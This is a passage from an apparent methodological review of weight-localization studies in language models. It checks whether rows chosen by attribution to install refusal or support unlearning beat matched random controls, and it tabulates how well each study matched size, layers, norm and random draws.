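| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

With three random draws, no single comparison in this table can give a p-value below 0.25. But the selected rows beat the random draws by a wide margin in all five comparisons, and neither the number of selected rows nor their layers can explain that.

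Part of the gap between the selected and random edits might come from how much each damages the model. The unedited model refused 0.488 of the hate prompts, and the random edits lowered that rate, so the selected rows gained 0.54 over the control but only 0.33 over the unedited model. The problem is probably worse when 10% of rows are edited. In a separate test on the base version of the model, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from 10.6 to more than 20,000, and a model in that state can't write a recognizable refusal. The selected edits for medical and legal prompts left perplexity at about 40 to 52, because the method avoids rows that matter for language. For those two types of harm, the difference in refusal may largely reflect how much more the random edits damaged the model.

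Eswar and colleagues' second control also picks rows at random, but it went through the same search over 36 settings as the real method, and that search favours edits that keep perplexity at or below 100. These random edits reached refusal rates of 0.05 to 0.38, compared with 0.82 to 0.95 for the attribution methods on hate and crime. Random rows therefore fail both when they match the layers and when the model still works. The case for the rows chosen by attribution is already good, though a control that met both conditions at once would be better.

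Layers explain nearly all of another result in the paper. Before the refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important in the base model and measured perplexity. Lower perplexity means that the method chose rows whose removal does less harm to the model.

| Method | Its own rows | Random rows, same number in each layer | Random rows, whole model |
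|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 459 | 762,286 |
| IG | 98 | 1,301 | 762,286 |

LRP looks about 900 times better than random rows from the whole model, but it is worse than random rows from the same layers. IG's choice of rows adds some benefit, although most of its advantage also comes from the layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with a combined ranking, which scored 66, and conclude that layers alone do not explain its success. That is right for the combined ranking, but the comparison obscures the fact that LRP by itself did worse than the same-layer control.

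The refusal rows are not unique either, since the top 1% of rows under LRP and the top 1% under IG both installed refusal while sharing only 3% to 6% of their combined members. The edits also affected more than the target behavior. The refusal rate on a test of harmless questions that look harmful rose from 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 points after the hate and crime edits.

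### Why training and zeroing give different answers

Many sets of units work in both the refusal and unlearning experiments, but random sets fail for refusal and do well for unlearning. The difference may lie in the intervention. Zeroing a row can only remove what the row already does, so the set has to contain units that contribute to the targeted behavior. Training can adapt whichever weights are selected, and a random 10% of a model's value vectors is enough. The earlier results mostly fit this pattern. Xu's head ablations and the column edits in *DV-Lens* beat their random controls by wide margins, the neuron edits against repetition loops did so in some settings, and training with random masks worked about as well as training the full model.

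If this is right, whether training a set succeeds or fails is weak evidence of where a model stores something. A study of storage needs a known answer, as in LACUNA, and a score for how well the method recovers it, whereas a study of interventions needs a matched random set and an outcome that someone cares about. Passing one test does not imply passing the other. The localization score in *Storage Is Not Strategy* found the right route almost every time but did not help in choosing the intervention, and the methods that beat random selection on LACUNA had no way of finding the stored data.

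None of the studies below reports matching all four properties with more than one random draw. For ablations and edits, the norm column refers to the strength of the disturbance.

| Study and comparison | Size | Layers | Norm | Draws and seeds | Did the selected or planted set do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, three search methods | Matched | Not stated | Not stated | Unmatched: three random seeds, one result per method | No |
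| Lee and colleagues, planted region | Matched | Matched on average | Not stated | Matched: five seeds each | No reliable difference |
| Boglioni and colleagues, known weights against other methods | Unmatched | Unmatched | Not stated | Not stated | Often, but with no random control |
| Qian and colleagues, two routes | Matched | Not stated | Not stated | Matched | No, LoRA won wherever the fact was |
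| Qian and colleagues, selection methods | Matched | Not stated | Not stated | Matched on LACUNA | Mostly no on TOFU data, mostly yes on LACUNA |
| Eswar and colleagues, refusal | Matched | Matched | Not stated | Three draws, no training | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, lookup components | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Yes, against other localization methods |
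| Xu, head ablations | Matched | Matched | Unmatched | One draw at first, up to ten later | Usually |
| Cui and colleagues, column edits | Matched | Matched | Matched | One draw | Yes, but the direction of the edit also differed |
| Lazaridis and colleagues, repetition loops | Matched | Matched | Unmatched | Five draws | In four of eight settings |
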